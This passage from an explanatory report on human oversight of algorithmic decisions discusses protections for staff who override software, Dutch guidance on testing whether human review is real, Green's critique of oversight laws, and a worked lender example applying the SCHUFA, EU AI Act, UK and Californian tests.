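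The British and Californian tests focus on what the human does, while the CJEU focused on how much the outcome depends on the score. The two approaches can lead to different results. An employee may understand a score, read the whole file and have full authority to disagree, yet follow the score in nearly every case because disagreeing could cost her a bonus. California's test covers whether she has authority, but doesn't explicitly cover whether using it would hurt her.

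### Protecting people who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and taxi services, which often use software to assign jobs or suspend accounts. These companies must employ enough people to oversee the software and give them the authority to override its decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat those people for doing so. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

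EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how well the protection works. It should help an employee whose manager punishes her for a particular override. It may do less for one who misses a target for finished cases because she checked each file carefully. Her employer could say it was disciplining her for slow work, and she would have to show that she was slow because of the oversight she was hired to provide. A court might accept the discipline as "adverse treatment", but a rule against such targets would be easier to enforce.

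*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes these pressures in more detail. It warns that daily quotas can leave people too little time to decide well, and that staff may avoid overrides if their employer punishes mistakes harshly. In one invented example, a manager gets an automated warning about an underperforming employee. He sees at once that the system has named the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct it.

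The document also helps explain why Polish job centre clerks changed so few profiles. Their handbook said the system recorded every change. According to research the authority cites, a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests several ways to find out whether human review is real:

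- Count how often staff reject the system's output, as a starting point for further investigation.
- Have staff decide some cases before the system does, then compare the results.
- Add randomly chosen people to the cases that the system selected, so that staff can't assume every case deserves suspicion.
- Slip in deliberately wrong outputs and see whether staff notice.

Anthropic used the last method to test whether people read its permission prompts. An employer would learn far more from doing the same than from its override rate. However, the authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. Allegheny County's monthly meetings about overrides seem to have had that effect.

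The authority published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. It asks organisations to give reviewers manageable workloads and genuine authority, and to monitor override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority said in the consultation version that the guidance was not a checklist. It therefore gives organisations useful questions but no threshold, such as a minimum number of minutes per case, for judging whether they have done enough.

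### Green's case against human oversight

All of these rules are based on the assumption that people can catch a system's mistakes if they have enough time and authority. Green (2022) challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.

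Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. He argues that governments find these policies attractive because an algorithm with a human reviewer seems to reconcile two aims that have long conflicted. Governments want officials to treat everyone consistently, which favours fixed rules, and also to respond to each person's circumstances, which requires discretion.

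In his view, this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide on its own may adopt it once someone has to approve the results. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the result. The EDPS shares part of this concern and says organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

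Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but only after they justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with a human in charge.

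The best evidence against his claim about human ability comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers avoided many of the errors that a software fault could have caused. This suggests that oversight can work. But the workers had advantages that people in other jobs often lack, so their success gives little reason to assume that oversight will work elsewhere.

It also exposes a practical problem with Green's proposal. Researchers learned how well the county's workers handled wrong scores only because the software malfunctioned in real use, and an agency seeking approval would not yet have such data. It could test staff on invented cases, but people may behave differently when nobody's welfare is at stake. A limited trial under temporary approval would be better, similar to how Penda Health gave its tool to half of its clinicians at first.

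One approval might not be enough, either. In Kentucky, much of the initial change in bail decisions wore off within five years, so an evaluation from the first few months would have become misleading. Regular tests like those the Dutch authority suggests could show whether people were still correcting the system. They would complement Green's review of whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

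### Testing one lender

A hypothetical example shows what evidence the SCHUFA standard might require. A lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month, 200 of them from applicants who score below its cut-off. Loan officers read every file and may approve anyone, but they refuse 190 of those 200 applicants, or 95%, which looks like refusal "in almost all cases".

The lender replies that its officers would have refused most of these people anyway. To check, it asks them to record a decision on each file before they see the score. Suppose this trial could have produced either of two results:

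| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before seeing the score | 184 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Refusals after seeing the score | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Net change | 6 | 100 |
| Share of intended approvals that became refusals | 38% | 91% |

With result A, the score mostly confirms what the officers already thought, so it would be odd to say that the lender draws strongly on it. With result B, the lender clearly does draw strongly on the score. A court that considered only the final refusal rate would treat the two results alike.

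If the lender has not run such a trial, its ordinary records could still help. If officers refused 35% of applicants one point above the cut-off and 90% of those one point below it, that jump would be strong evidence that the cut-off is driving their decisions. The evidence would be weaker if another rule, such as a demand for extra documents, applied at the same score. Albright also looked for this kind of jump in Kentucky.

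The extra work of departing from the score helps to explain why officers change their minds. Refusing a low-scoring applicant takes 3 minutes, while approving one takes 25, because the officer has to write a justification and get a manager's signature. With result B, officers initially wanted to approve 110 of these applicants, which would take about 40 hours a month more than refusing them. The same paperwork would make little difference with result A, where they wanted to approve only 16. A burdensome procedure is therefore a reason to investigate a lender, but it does not prove that the lender relies on the score.

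A staff target could reveal more. Suppose officers lose a bonus if together they approve more than 10 low-scoring applicants in a month. If they decided each case on its merits and approved 10 on average, the number would typically vary by about 3 from month to month. If it is 9 or 10 every month for a year, the limit is probably determining how many of these applicants get a loan. The lender's agreement rate wouldn't show this, because it would stay at 95%.

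A rejected applicant would have none of this evidence. Under the federal court's October 2026 ruling, she would not need it at first, because she could rely on the timing of her refusal. SCHUFA could then try to rebut the presumption with result A, if the lender agreed to share it. With result B, the lender's records would support her claim.

The other rules could still classify the lender differently. The table assumes result B and applies the wording of each test, leaving aside any exceptions for financial companies:

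| Test | What matters | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the lender draws on the score | The score is an automated decision |
| EU AI Act | Whether the system profiles people for a listed use | The exemption is not available, whatever the officers do |
| UK | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Uncertain, because officers read the files but rarely act on their own view |
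| California | Whether a human can interpret the score, consider other information and change the decision | Probably a human decision, at least on paper |

The bonus rule makes the Californian answer less certain. Officers who have already approved 10 low-scoring applicants in a month are still allowed to approve an eleventh, but they would lose part of their pay.
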